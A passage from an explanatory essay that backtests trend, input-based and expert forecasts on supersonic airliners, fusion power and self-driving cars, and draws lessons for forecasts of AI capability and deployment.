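A forecaster in the early 1960s could have known about most of these problems. The US military had been receiving complaints about sonic booms since the mid-1950s. Douglas Aircraft warned the Air Force that a supersonic airliner would need almost unlimited resources and might never make a profit. In 1961 Sir William Hildred, the head of the International Air Transport Association, argued that the aircraft's price and running costs would cripple the airlines. The forecast of 1,250 sales was presented at a conference of the same association six years later.

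The oil crisis was harder to foresee, but it only worsened a business that was already bad. Pan Am and TWA, whose options had done the most to make Concorde look like a commercial prospect, gave them up in January 1973, about nine months before the oil embargo. The 747 was already flying, and the airlines could compare the costs.

Still, a warning from an expert isn't enough to identify a failure in advance. Many of the people who expected supersonic airliners to succeed also expected the 747 to have a short career, and it became the best-selling large jet of its time. Hildred's warning was more useful than their forecasts because it was about running costs, which anyone could have estimated from fuel and payload figures. The Office of Technology Assessment later tracked the cost of supersonic flight relative to subsonic flight and thought the gap would keep shrinking, but only two supersonic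 airliners had ever flown, so it had very little data for the trend.

### Supersonic flight in late 2026

The American ban may soon end. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to allow civil supersonic flight over land if the boom's pressure at the surface stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. According to the proposal, the 1973 ban used speed as a stand-in for noise because researchers couldn't then identify an acceptable level of boom. The comment period closed in August 2026, and a presidential order requires the FAA to finish the noise standard by June 2027.

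NASA is testing one way to reduce the noise with the X-59, a research aircraft whose long, thin shape should keep the shock waves from merging, so that people below hear a thump. It first flew supersonically on 5 June 2026. *NASA X-59 Reaches Mach 1.53 in First Year of Flight Testing* (Comoglio, 2026) reports 41 flights by late October. NASA still has to measure how loud the thump is, and the aircraft carries no passengers.

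The American company Boom Supersonic uses a different technique for Overture, its planned airliner for 60 to 80 passengers. If an aircraft flies only slightly faster than sound at the right height, the shock waves bend away before they reach the ground. Boom demonstrated this with a small test aircraft in 2025. According to Aerospace America, the technique works at Mach 1.1 to 1.3, about 30% to 50% faster than an ordinary airliner at Mach 0.85. Overture should reach Mach 1.7 over the sea, twice the speed of an ordinary airliner. A passenger flying across the United States would therefore save much less time than one crossing the Atlantic.

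Boom forecasts at least 600 routes for Overture, has orders from United, American and Japan Airlines, and wants to deliver the first aircraft in 2029. In 2022 it delayed the planned completion of the first aircraft from 2025 to 2026, with a first flight in 2027. General Electric, Safran and Honeywell said at the time that they had no plans to build civil supersonic engines, so Boom is developing its own. Aviation Week's *Boom Fires Up First Superpower Engine Core Prototype* (2026) reports that Boom's engineers first ran the engine's prototype core in November 2026. Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United, said in October that Overture would arrive later than 2029. Forecast International's *Boom Supersonic* puts its arrival in the 2030s.

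Boom also plans to use the engine core in gas turbines for AI data centres, and says the profits will pay for the airliner. If that works, it will cover the development cost, which the British and French governments had to absorb for Concorde. A new rule on sonic booms would open routes that Concorde never had. Neither the turbine profits nor the rule would lower the fuel burned per seat. If Overture eventually sells in the hundreds, the forecasts of the 1960s will seem to have come true half a century late, though a tester with a 20-year horizon would still score them as misses.

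### Which AI forecasts could fail this way

Forecasts of AI divide the same way. A forecast that extends METR's time horizon is about capability, while forecasts of AI companies' revenue, jobs lost to AI or faster economic growth are about deployment. The supersonic case is a reason to doubt the deployment forecasts, because a system that can do a job may still cost more than the alternative or meet objections from people who never agreed to bear its side effects.

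Some forecasts fall between predicting feasibility and predicting adoption. The large 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 asked when machines could do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers, and told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Concorde would have met a similar standard for speed but not for cost. Respondents who took the wording seriously had to forecast costs, which the aviation experts of the 1960s got badly wrong, but could leave out regulation and public opposition.

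Even a forecast about AI capabilities alone can depend on customers. Compute-based forecasts usually assume that companies will keep spending more on training, which they will do only while they expect someone to pay for the results. Boeing needed federal money to build the 2707, and it stopped work on the prototype when Congress ended the funding.

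## Fusion power

A fusion reactor would make electricity from the process that powers the Sun, in which light atomic nuclei join into heavier ones and release energy. Nuclei repel each other, so in practice the fuel must be heated to about 100 million degrees or more for them to collide fast enough to fuse. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons, and it would melt any wall it touched. Tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that Soviet physicists developed in the 1950s, hold the plasma in place with magnetic fields. Laser fusion machines crush a tiny pellet of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it flies apart.

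Governments have funded fusion research since about 1950, and the field has good records. Its main measure of performance grew exponentially for decades, the US government published a plan with dates and prices, and fusion scientists have made many dated predictions. So we can test all three forecasting methods on the same technology.

### The triple product and energy gain

A plasma is more likely to give back more energy than it takes in if it is dense, hot and good at keeping its heat. Researchers combine these properties in one number:

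triple product = density × temperature × energy confinement time

The energy confinement time is roughly how long the plasma would take to cool if the heating stopped. Fusion scientists give temperatures in kiloelectronvolts (keV), each worth about 11.6 million degrees. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles results from fusion experiments since 1957 and projections for ITER, a very large tokamak that an international partnership is building in France. ITER should reach 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre at 20 keV, with a confinement time of 3.7 seconds. Multiplying these three numbers gives a triple product of 7.4 × 10²¹ keV s per cubic metre, and all triple products below use the same unit. A power plant would need about 5 × 10²¹ or more, according to *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* (Wurzel, 2019).

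The number is useful because of how fusion power and heat loss vary. Fusion power rises with the square of density, because more nuclei make more collisions. Between 10 and 30 keV it also rises roughly with the square of temperature, as Cordey, Goldston and Parker (1992), in *Progress Toward a Tokamak Fusion Reactor*, explain. Leaving out constants:

fusion power = density² × temperature²

heat loss = density × temperature ÷ confinement time

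fusion power ÷ heat loss = density × temperature × confinement time

Energy gain, a more direct measure, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that the heating system puts into the plasma or, in laser fusion, by the energy of the laser pulse. A gain of 1 is scientific breakeven. At ignition, the fusion reactions keep the plasma hot by themselves. ITER's designers aim for a gain of 10. Gain leaves out most of the electricity that the magnets, lasers and heating systems use, so a machine can pass breakeven and still consume far more power than it could generate.

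### Extending the trend

For the backtest we need three record-setting tokamaks from Wurzel and Hsu's data, plus their projection for ITER.

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, MIT | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR, Princeton | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER, France | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

Suppose a forecaster in 1984 wants to know when a tokamak will reach ITER's triple product. From T-3 to Alcator C, the triple product grew 6,000-fold, which is 12.6 doublings in 15 years, or one every 1.2 years. ITER's is 62 times Alcator C's, or another 5.9 doublings. At 1.2 years each, those would take about seven years, so the forecast is 1991.

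A forecaster in 1995 has a choice of trends:

| Data used | Growth | Doubling time | Doublings left | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 to 1984 | 6,000-fold | 1.2 years | 5.9 | 1991 |
| 1969 to 1995 | 39,500-fold | 1.7 years | 3.2 | 2000 |
| 1984 to 1995 | 6.6-fold | 4.0 years | 3.2 | 2008 |

If ITER reaches its target in 2039, these forecasts will have been 48, 39 and 31 years too early. All three are false forecasts on a 20-year horizon. SPARC, a much smaller tokamak that the American company Commonwealth Fusion is finishing, may come close to the target sooner. The values that Wurzel and Hsu list for it, with a date of 2027, multiply to about 6.2 × 10²¹. Even 2027 would be 19 years after the latest forecast in the table.

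Wurzel and Hsu compiled their data long after 1995, so figures from the time are a useful check on the result. Cordey and colleagues, three leading fusion scientists, gave the best triple product as 1.5 × 10¹⁷ in 1971 and 9 × 10²⁰ in 1991, and said that ignition would take about 7 × 10²¹. Those figures imply a doubling every 1.6 years and ignition-level plasmas by about 1996. But the three scientists knew that no existing machine could reach ignition, so they worked from a construction schedule instead. They thought ITER might produce its first plasma in about 2005 and start running on deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen that make the easiest fuel, in about 2008. That was 12 years later than their own data implied, but still far too early.

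People sometimes cite the triple product's growth as proof that fusion progressed as fast as computer chips did under Moore's law. *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), an essay from the American think tank IFP, objects that technologies which barely work usually improve much faster than that. The first fission reactor produced half a watt in 1942, and by 1954 submarine reactors produced ten million watts, a doubling every six months. By this standard the tokamak's growth was slow, and the large multiples mostly reflect how poor the early machines were.

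### Where the triple product misleads

The backtest treats the triple product as one quantity, but Wurzel and Hsu warn that while higher density can make up for shorter confinement, and vice versa, neither can make up for a plasma that is too cold. The derivation above holds only between about 10 and 30 keV. Alcator C's density and confinement time were high enough for breakeven, but it set its record at 1.5 keV, where deuterium and tritium fuse thousands of times more slowly than at 20 keV.

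TFTR had the opposite imbalance. At 43 keV, its record plasma was hotter than a reactor needs, but its density multiplied by its confinement time was less than a quarter of Alcator C's. ITER will need 20 times TFTR's density times confinement time, although its triple product is only nine times TFTR's. A forecaster in 1995 who noticed this, and assumed that density times confinement time would double every four years, would have predicted that a machine would reach ITER's level in about 2012 instead of 2008.

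The plasma with the record triple product also didn't have the record gain. TFTR's 1995 plasma had a gain of 0.16. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, reached 0.63 in 1997 with a triple product about 40% lower. That is still the highest gain for any tokamak.

A forecaster could have extended gain instead. JET reached a gain of 0.12 in 1991 and 0.63 in 1997, doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, gain would have reached ITER's target of 10 in about 2007. This agrees with the most cautious of the triple-product forecasts and is just as wrong. Part of the rise came from using more tritium in the fuel, since JET's operators put tritium into only two of the machine's 16 fuel injectors in 1991.

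A different problem is that a triple product that means near-ignition in a tokamak doesn't mean the same in laser fusion, where a fuel pellet burns for less than a billionth of a second. In 2014 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reached a triple product of 1.1 × 10²², well above ITER's target. Someone who had written down only the triple product threshold could say that the 2008 forecast was just six years late, even though the plasma was at about 5 keV and NIF's gain was still around 0.03 in 2019.

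### Why the records stopped

Bigger tokamaks keep their heat longer. As a rule of thumb, doubling a tokamak's radius might quadruple the confinement time, but doubling every dimension multiplies the volume by eight, and the cost rises steeply. So the triple product rose as long as funders kept paying for larger machines. The three largest, TFTR, JET and Japan's JT-60, began with funding from the 1970s, when oil was scarce and governments were worried about energy.

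According to IFP, annual US fusion funding rose from $24 million in 1967 to $316 million in 1977 and peaked at $468.5 million in 1984. Oil prices fell by almost 70% in real terms between 1981 and 1986, making fusion seem less urgent. The government mothballed a large machine at Livermore the day after workers finished building it, and cancelled it in 1986 without running an experiment. It then cancelled two proposed successors to TFTR, in 1990 and 1991. In 1996 a $100 million cut ended a third, smaller proposal and led to the closure of TFTR itself.

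The remaining project was ITER, whose first full design, finished in 1997, would have cost $10 billion. The partners switched to a smaller version, estimated at $5 billion, and began construction in 2006. The official cost has since risen to $22 billion. Nobody has built a tokamak that is both larger than those of the 1980s and powerful enough to set a new triple-product record, so TFTR's record still stands.

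A forecaster in the early 1990s could have seen much of this coming. Cordey and colleagues wrote that budgets made the next American machine unlikely, so ITER would have to do that machine's work. They put ITER's first plasma at about 2005 at the earliest, so an extrapolation that gave 1996 or 2000 contradicted the published schedule. As with Stine's speed curve, the forecaster needed to ask which machine was next.

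Extrapolating from smaller machines to larger ones worked much better than extrapolating over time. In the early 1980s researchers fitted a formula to results from small and medium-sized tokamaks, giving confinement time from a machine's size, electric current, shape and heating power. The formula predicted the confinement times of TFTR, JET and JT-60 with an average error of 4% and a spread of 12%. Physicists could predict quite accurately what a larger tokamak would do, but not when anyone would pay for it.

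### The American plan of 1976

The best input-based forecast of fusion is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement* (1976), from the Energy Research and Development Administration, the US agency then in charge of the research. It contains five schedules, called "Logics," for reaching a demonstration reactor that utilities could copy, with dates that depend on the funding.

| Schedule | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 on, in 1978 dollars |
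|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Steady research | Possibly never | No total |
| Logic II | Moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Going faster saves money up to a point, because a slow programme must keep its laboratories running longer. In Logic II, $10.1 billion of the $16.2 billion would have gone on operations.

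We can turn this into the kind of forecast an input-based method gives for AI, with money as the resource and about $15 billion as the amount needed to reach the goal. Annual funding rose about 13-fold between 1967 and 1977, or roughly sevenfold after inflation, which is a doubling every 3.5 years. If that growth had continued from 1977, when funding was about $340 million in 1978 dollars, total spending would have reached $15 billion in about 1989. If funding had stayed at $340 million, it would have taken until 2021. The same estimate of the amount needed therefore gives dates 32 years apart, depending on what you assume about budgets.

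Both dates are oversimplified. The first is based on the government spending over $3 billion a year on fusion by 1989, more than three times the highest annual figure in Logic III for the 1980s. The second leaves out the planners' warning that steady funding might never produce a reactor, because running the laboratories would use up most of the money and leave too little for new machines.

Actual funding fell short of every schedule that led to a reactor. It reached a record $468.5 million in 1984, worth about $295 million in 1978 dollars, while Logic II called for $413 million that year and Logic III for about $650 million. IFP reports that American funding has stayed below even the level of Logic I since the 1980s.

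### Was the plan wrong if the money never came?

The planners can reasonably say that their forecast didn't fail, because they promised a reactor in 1998 only if Congress paid for Logic III, and it didn't. They also said that steady research, the path the country took, might never produce a reactor, which is roughly what happened.

This defence only covers what the government didn't fund. The machines that were funded arrived nearly on time but performed worse than their builders had hoped. The government funded TFTR, which planners expected to start in mid-1981. It produced its first plasma in 1982, a small delay for a machine of that kind. The programme's leaders meant it to reach breakeven, but its best gain was 0.28, in 1994. JET's designers, working with European money, also aimed for breakeven, and JET fell short too.

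The cost estimates look doubtful as well. For Logic II, the planners allowed $400 million for an ignition test reactor and $800 million for an experimental reactor that would generate electricity. ITER won't generate electricity, and its official cost is roughly $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, more than five times the larger figure. International politics and redesigns account for some of the gap, so we can't tell what an American machine of the 1980s would have cost. But the $15 billion on which the forecast was conditioned was itself an estimate, and it was probably too low.

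To get an actual date from the plan, a reader also had to predict what Congress would do, which the planners left to others. A backtest should therefore count the five schedules as neither hits nor misses, but it should score any date that someone gave without the funding condition. Excluding the schedules shouldn't count in the method's favor, because the plan doesn't show that an input-based forecast works when the money arrives. The same rule should apply to compute-based forecasts of AI.

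### What fusion scientists and agencies predicted

Fusion scientists stated their expectations so often that a survey seems to have been unnecessary. In the 1970s physicists joked that a reactor was always 20 years away. Becker (2025), in *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI*, notes that the figure is now usually 30 years. IFP and Becker report several of the dated forecasts in this table.

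| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Lyman Spitzer, Princeton | If early tests succeeded, what was in essence a prototype power reactor running within a decade | The machine reached one million degrees instead of 100 million |
| Early 1970s | Robert Hirsch, head of US fusion research | Breakeven within 10 years | No tokamak has reached it |
| 1980 | US Congress, in the Magnetic Fusion Engineering Act | Demonstration reactor by 2000 | The government never provided the funds |
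| 1992 | Cordey and colleagues | ITER's first plasma in about 2005 | ITER is still under construction |
| 1997 | ITER's planners | Completion in 2008 | The partners redesigned it |
| 2006 | ITER's planners | Operation in 2016 | Completion now expected around 2034 |
| 2021 | Helion, an American company | Net electricity by 2024 | Missed |

Spitzer had some reason for optimism. Physicists had built a fission reactor four years after discovering fission, and had developed the hydrogen bomb in less than three years. Spitzer also made the forecast conditional, and proposed to find out within four years whether controlled fusion was possible. But Spitzer's theory treated the plasma as a collection of independent particles, and real plasma churned and leaked out of the magnetic field much faster than the theory predicted.

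The forecasts for ITER are easiest to compare because they all concern the same project. The expected wait was about 13 years in 1992, 11 in 1997, 10 in 2006 and about nine in 2025, so it shortened by about four years over 33 years. The milestones differ a little, and the machine planned in 1992 was larger than the one now under construction, but forecasters consistently put the milestone roughly a decade away.

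IFP's history concentrates on disappointments, so the table probably makes fusion scientists look worse than a random sample of their forecasts would. Still, Spitzer and Hirsch, who made the two errors on the technical side, both ran programmes and needed support for them. Stine, who also expected commercial fusion soon, had no laboratory to fund.

### Fusion in late 2026

Laser fusion has passed breakeven. In December 2022, NIF released 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy from a 2.0-megajoule laser pulse, a gain of about 1.5. By April 2025, eight of its experiments had exceeded a gain of 1. The best produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026). In February 2026, NIF's director reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) that damage to the optics had led to a temporary limit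 on the laser's energy. In March, the laboratory still listed 8.6 megajoules as the record (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026).

Private companies give the earliest dates for power plants. In July 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced that it had raised $4 billion in total. Its SPARC tokamak has unusually strong magnets made from high-temperature superconductors. At a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, the fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field allows 16 times the power. SPARC, which is about 24 feet across, can therefore aim for performance similar to that of ITER, which is about 100 feet across.

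*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), posted on CFS's own site in late August, says SPARC will start operating "in coming months." The company's engineers designed SPARC for a gain above 10, so it could fall well short and still exceed 1. *Less Than 10 Years?* (August, 2026) reported in June that CFS had applied to connect a power plant to the grid in the 2030s. According to Becker, Pacific Fusion expects net energy in the early 2030s, and Helion, which missed its 2024 date, still says it will supply Microsoft with fusion power by 2028.

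Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker that fusion machines usually take 10 to 15 years after start-up to get close to their best performance. If SPARC starts in early 2027 and follows that pattern, it will reach that point between 2037 and 2042. Commonwealth Fusion has reasons to expect faster progress, since it is relying on decades of tokamak data and had tested 13 of SPARC's main magnets by August. Neither side is neutral, because the company needs investors and Loarte works for the rival project. But Loarte's figure comes from machines that have actually run, and the company's dates for a power plant don't include such a period.

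### The case against commercial fusion before 2050

The physicist John Holdren, President Obama's former science adviser, would bet against a successful commercial fusion reactor before 2050. He makes the case in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026), starting with the electricity that calculations of fusion gain leave out.

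In late 2023 JET produced 69 megajoules of fusion energy over six seconds, an average of 11.6 megawatts. About 80% of the energy from deuterium and tritium comes out as fast neutrons, and a power plant could convert at most 50% of that neutron energy to electricity. Holdren estimates that the 11.6 megawatts would yield about 7 megawatts of electricity, while JET drew about 500, or about 70 times as much. For NIF's best shot the ratio is about 80. NIF fires about two shots a day, and a laser power plant would need around ten a second, which is more than 400,000 times as many. NIF's fuel pellets cost around $10,000 each and would have to cost a few cents.

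These ratios are partly unfair to the newer machines. JET's copper magnets consumed enormous amounts of power, most of which superconducting magnets would save. JET's operators also weren't trying for a record gain in 2023, and its gain in 1997 was nearly twice as high. NIF's purpose is nuclear weapons research, so nobody designed it to be efficient.

Holdren's other points apply to almost any reactor that runs on deuterium and tritium. The neutrons weaken the structure and make it radioactive, so operators might have to replace parts often, using remote equipment. Tritium hardly exists in nature, so a plant would have to breed its own in a lithium-containing blanket around the plasma. Becker reports that nobody has built a full-scale blanket, and that no facility exists for testing materials under the neutron bombardment they would face. Holdren adds that most of the cost of fission electricity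 comes from building the plant, and that the same will be true of fusion, so cheap fuel won't make its electricity cheap. In the fusion cost studies Holdren worked on, beating fission on price looked very hard.

In 2021, an argument based only on fusion's long record of missed dates would have wrongly ruled out NIF's breakeven a year later. Holdren's argument is better because it names the unsolved problems. It resembles the warnings about the running costs of supersonic airliners. His argument is weaker when it moves from a list of hard problems to the year 2050. Holdren thinks the remaining problems are "not much easier" than breakeven was, but he doesn't estimate how long each would take, and he says he hasn't followed the field closely since early 2017.

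Extending the trend in NIF's gain would still give a much earlier date. The gain rose from 1.5 to 4.13 in 28 months, doubling every 1.6 years. Closing Holdren's 80-fold gap takes 6.3 doublings, so at that rate laser fusion would produce as much electricity as it uses in about 2035. This calculation has the same weakness as the one for tokamaks in 1984, since it assumes a series of better machines with no account of who will build them. IFP is more hopeful than Holdren about the companies. It thinks at least one will probably build a working reactor, and that the remaining question is cost. SPARC's results over the next few years will show whether a tokamak can pass breakeven, and Holdren's bet doesn't rule out that it can.

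## Self-driving cars

In more than a dozen American cities, anyone can now use a phone to hail a driverless taxi. People still list self-driving cars with fusion and supersonic airliners among the technologies that failed to arrive, because carmakers and technology firms had promised much more and much sooner.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as self-driving. SAE International, an engineering society, grades cars by level of automation. A Level 2 car steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road. A Level 4 car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city. A Level 5 car could drive wherever and whenever a person could. The taxis are Level 4. Nobody has built a Level 5 car, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a research group that American insurers fund.

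### What people forecast

MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* lists Google's early promises. Most of the other promises in the table come from Gizmodo, Automotive World, *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021) and The Lowdown Blog (2019), which reprinted a New York Times report.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Type | Outcome by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
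| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Self-driving cars available to everyone by 2017 | Deployment | No public service |
| 2013 | Insurance Information Institute | Truly autonomous cars populate US roads in 15 to 20 years | Deployment | Not due until 2028 |
| 2015 | Google | A final product by 2020 | Capability | Driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix |
| 2015 | Wang Jing, Baidu | Driverless cars on sale in China by 2020 | Deployment | None on sale |
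| 2016 | Business Insider | 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, with some hedging | Deployment | Nowhere near |
| 2016 | Ford | Thousands of fully autonomous vehicles in operation by 2021 | Deployment | None in operation |
| 2016 | Anthony Foxx, US transport secretary | Fully autonomous cars everywhere by 2021 | Deployment | In the US, a public service only around Phoenix |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | Deployment | Almost none |
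| 2018 | Carmakers and technology firms | Thousands of self-driving taxis in 2019 | Deployment | Most never appeared |

Eight of these forecasts have reached their deadlines, and the seven about deployment all failed. The eighth, Google's promise of a product by 2020, can be counted as met because Google's project, renamed Waymo in 2016, opened its Phoenix taxi service in 2020. This is a generous reading, since a "final product" probably meant more than taxis in one metropolitan area.

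The table exaggerates how badly people forecast, because most of these sources focused on broken promises. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, for example, includes only predictions that failed, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate. More cautious forecasts like the insurers' got less attention. Most of the optimists were also selling something. By 2019 some had changed their minds, and Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles."

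These were individual promises rather than a survey of experts. The closest thing to such a survey is a question about self-driving trucks that AI researchers answered in a much longer questionnaire.

### Extending California's disengagement figures

Companies that test self-driving cars in California with a safety driver must report to the state each year how many miles the cars drove themselves and how often a person took over. Each takeover is called a disengagement, and the number of miles per disengagement gives a benchmark. Reporting years end in November.

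| Reporting year | Waymo's miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2015 | About 1,250 |
| 2016 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | About 13,200 |
| 2020 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | About 7,900 |

The first figure is converted from a rate in Waymo (2017), and the next two years' figures come from The Robot Report and Waymo (2019). The 2020 figure comes from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*.

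A forecaster in early 2019 would have had the first four years of data and needed a threshold for human-level driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, gives a rate for American drivers of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. A simple threshold is therefore 526,000 miles per disengagement, which treats every disengagement as a crash that the safety driver prevented.

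From 2015 to 2018 Waymo's figure rose 8.8-fold, which is 3.1 doublings in three years, or one every 0.96 years. The threshold was 48 times the 2018 figure, another 5.6 doublings, so extrapolating the trend gives 2023. Waymo's driverless service opened in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. That forecast was three years too late for the first city and right for the third, which made it much more accurate than the executives' forecasts.

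Other thresholds from Kalra and Paddock's figures move the date:

| Human-level threshold | Miles per event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash, including estimated unreported ones | 262,000 | 2022 |
| Reported crash | 526,000 | 2023 |
| Reported injury | 1.3 million | 2025 |
| Death | 92 million | 2030 |

The forecast also depends on which years are used. Waymo's figure quadrupled between 2015 and 2016. Leaving out that jump and extrapolating the growth from 2016 to 2018 gives 2028. A forecaster in early 2018 who used only the latest change, a 9% rise, would have predicted about 2069.

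The date of 2023 was also partly luck, because two errors in opposite directions roughly cancelled. The trend was too steep. It gives 47,000 miles per disengagement for 2020 and 97,000 for 2021, and the real figures were 29,945 and about 7,900. The threshold was also far too strict, since most disengagements don't prevent a crash. Google recorded roughly 340 disengagements in its first California report, and Fortune (2016) reported that the company's safety drivers had prevented 13 crashes. If one disengagement in 26 would have been a crash, the human-level threshold falls to about 20,000 miles per disengagement, and the trend reaches it in 2019.

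The same method did worse on Cruise, the self-driving company that General Motors bought in 2016. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Cruise went from more than 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to fewer than 3 in September 2016. The distance between disengagements doubled every two months, and extending that trend gives human-level driving by mid-2018. Cruise began charging passengers for driverless rides in 2022 and lost its California permits the next year, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

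### What the figures left out

The Robot Report notes that each company decides what counts as a disengagement. A safety driver who takes over at the first doubt makes a car look worse than a more relaxed driver would. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told IEEE Spectrum that it also matters whether the car could have pulled over safely by itself.

Companies also choose which roads they test on. Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* (2017) reports that most of Waymo's California miles in 2016 were on surface streets in and around Mountain View. The state doesn't require companies to report testing on private tracks, in simulation or in other states, so its figures covered a shrinking share of Waymo's work when the company moved much of it to Phoenix in 2017. In 2021 Waymo introduced a new vehicle, and the company's miles per disengagement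 fell by almost three-quarters while its driverless taxis were already operating in Arizona.

California's disengagement reports were better at separating serious self-driving programmes from the rest than at predicting when they would arrive. In Brad Ideas' *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, the software engineer Brad Templeton called disengagements a "messy statistic" but thought that, in the 2018 figures, only Waymo and Cruise showed signs of real capability. Those two companies went on to open California's first driverless taxi services. Although they had the best numbers, both publicly dismissed them as evidence, which goes a little too far. Waymo complained that disengagements gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities, and Kyle Vogt of Cruise called the idea that they showed readiness for commercial use "a myth," according to Claims Journal (2020).

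### Why demonstrations misled people

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way, though they worked the pedals. Driverless taxis did not open to the public for another 25 years. A demonstration covers at most a few thousand miles, and the failures that decide whether a car is safe happen much less often than once in that distance.

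If a car fails at random once every so many miles, then

chance of a perfect trip = (1 − 1 ÷ miles per failure)^(miles in the trip)

We can compare a ten-mile demonstration with a real service. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives figures from the state regulator that imply about 51,000 rides a day in September 2026. Rides averaged 4.25 miles over the quarter, which gives about 217,000 passenger miles a day.

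| Miles per failure | Chance of a perfect ten-mile demonstration | Failures per day in the service |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | About 2,170 |
| 5,595 (Waymo's disengagement figure in 2017) | 99.8% | 39 |
| 526,000 (reported crashes, human drivers) | 99.998% | One every two or three days |

A car that fails once every 100 miles will usually impress the journalists who ride in it, but it needs to improve more than 5,000-fold to match human drivers on reported crashes. The distance between failures would have to double 12.4 times, which would take about 12 years at Waymo's early pace.

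Engineers call rare driving situations edge cases, and Waymo described them in 2019 as ones a driver might meet once in a lifetime or never. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 500,000 miles, about the average distance between reported crashes, so a car as safe as a person has to handle many situations that most drivers never meet. Nick Rogers, then head of engineering at Jaguar Land Rover, told Autocar in *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* that the industry could get 80% of the way "very, very quickly," and that the rest would take longer.

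Proving that a car is safe enough is a separate problem. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, with a given confidence, that its death rate is no worse than a chosen level:

miles needed = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − death rate per mile)

American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, the formula requires them to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same cars about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe this way before selling them.

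Waymo has now driven about that minimum distance. It had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026, and *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reported in October that it had passed 300 million. But 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths, and a single death raises the minimum to about 435 million. The software also changed many times, so the miles don't all test the same version. Injuries and ordinary crashes happen much more often, so a few million miles can be enough to study them.

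### What an input-based forecast would have given

Test miles are the easiest resource to put into the formula. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, and Waymo's total passed 10 million by the end of 2018, a doubling about once a year. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gathers several estimates of how many miles a company would need to prove its cars safer than human drivers. With Kalra and Paddock's minimum added, the dates are these:

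| Estimate of the need | Miles | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kalra and Paddock, no deaths | 275 million | 2023 |
| Volvo, 50% safer | 5 billion | 2028 |
| Mobileye, 99.9% safer | 30 billion | 2030 |

Growth slowed, and Waymo reached 275 million driverless miles in 2026 instead of 2023. More importantly, it had already been selling driverless rides for years, because regulators let the service start with fewer miles than the estimates of what it would take to prove safety. A forecast based on how long an input takes to accumulate can be wrong because the goal doesn't require that much of it.

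The computing power needed was even harder to estimate. Tesla announced in 2016 that all its new cars had the hardware to drive themselves. It switched to a much faster computer in 2019, and in January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that owners who had paid for the self-driving software would need an even newer one. A forecast based on the cost of sensors would have given an optimistic date. According to Consumer Watchdog, Waymo said in early 2017 that it had found a way to cut the cost of its most expensive sensors by more than 90%, but cheaper sensors didn't solve the edge cases.

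### Driverless taxis in late 2026

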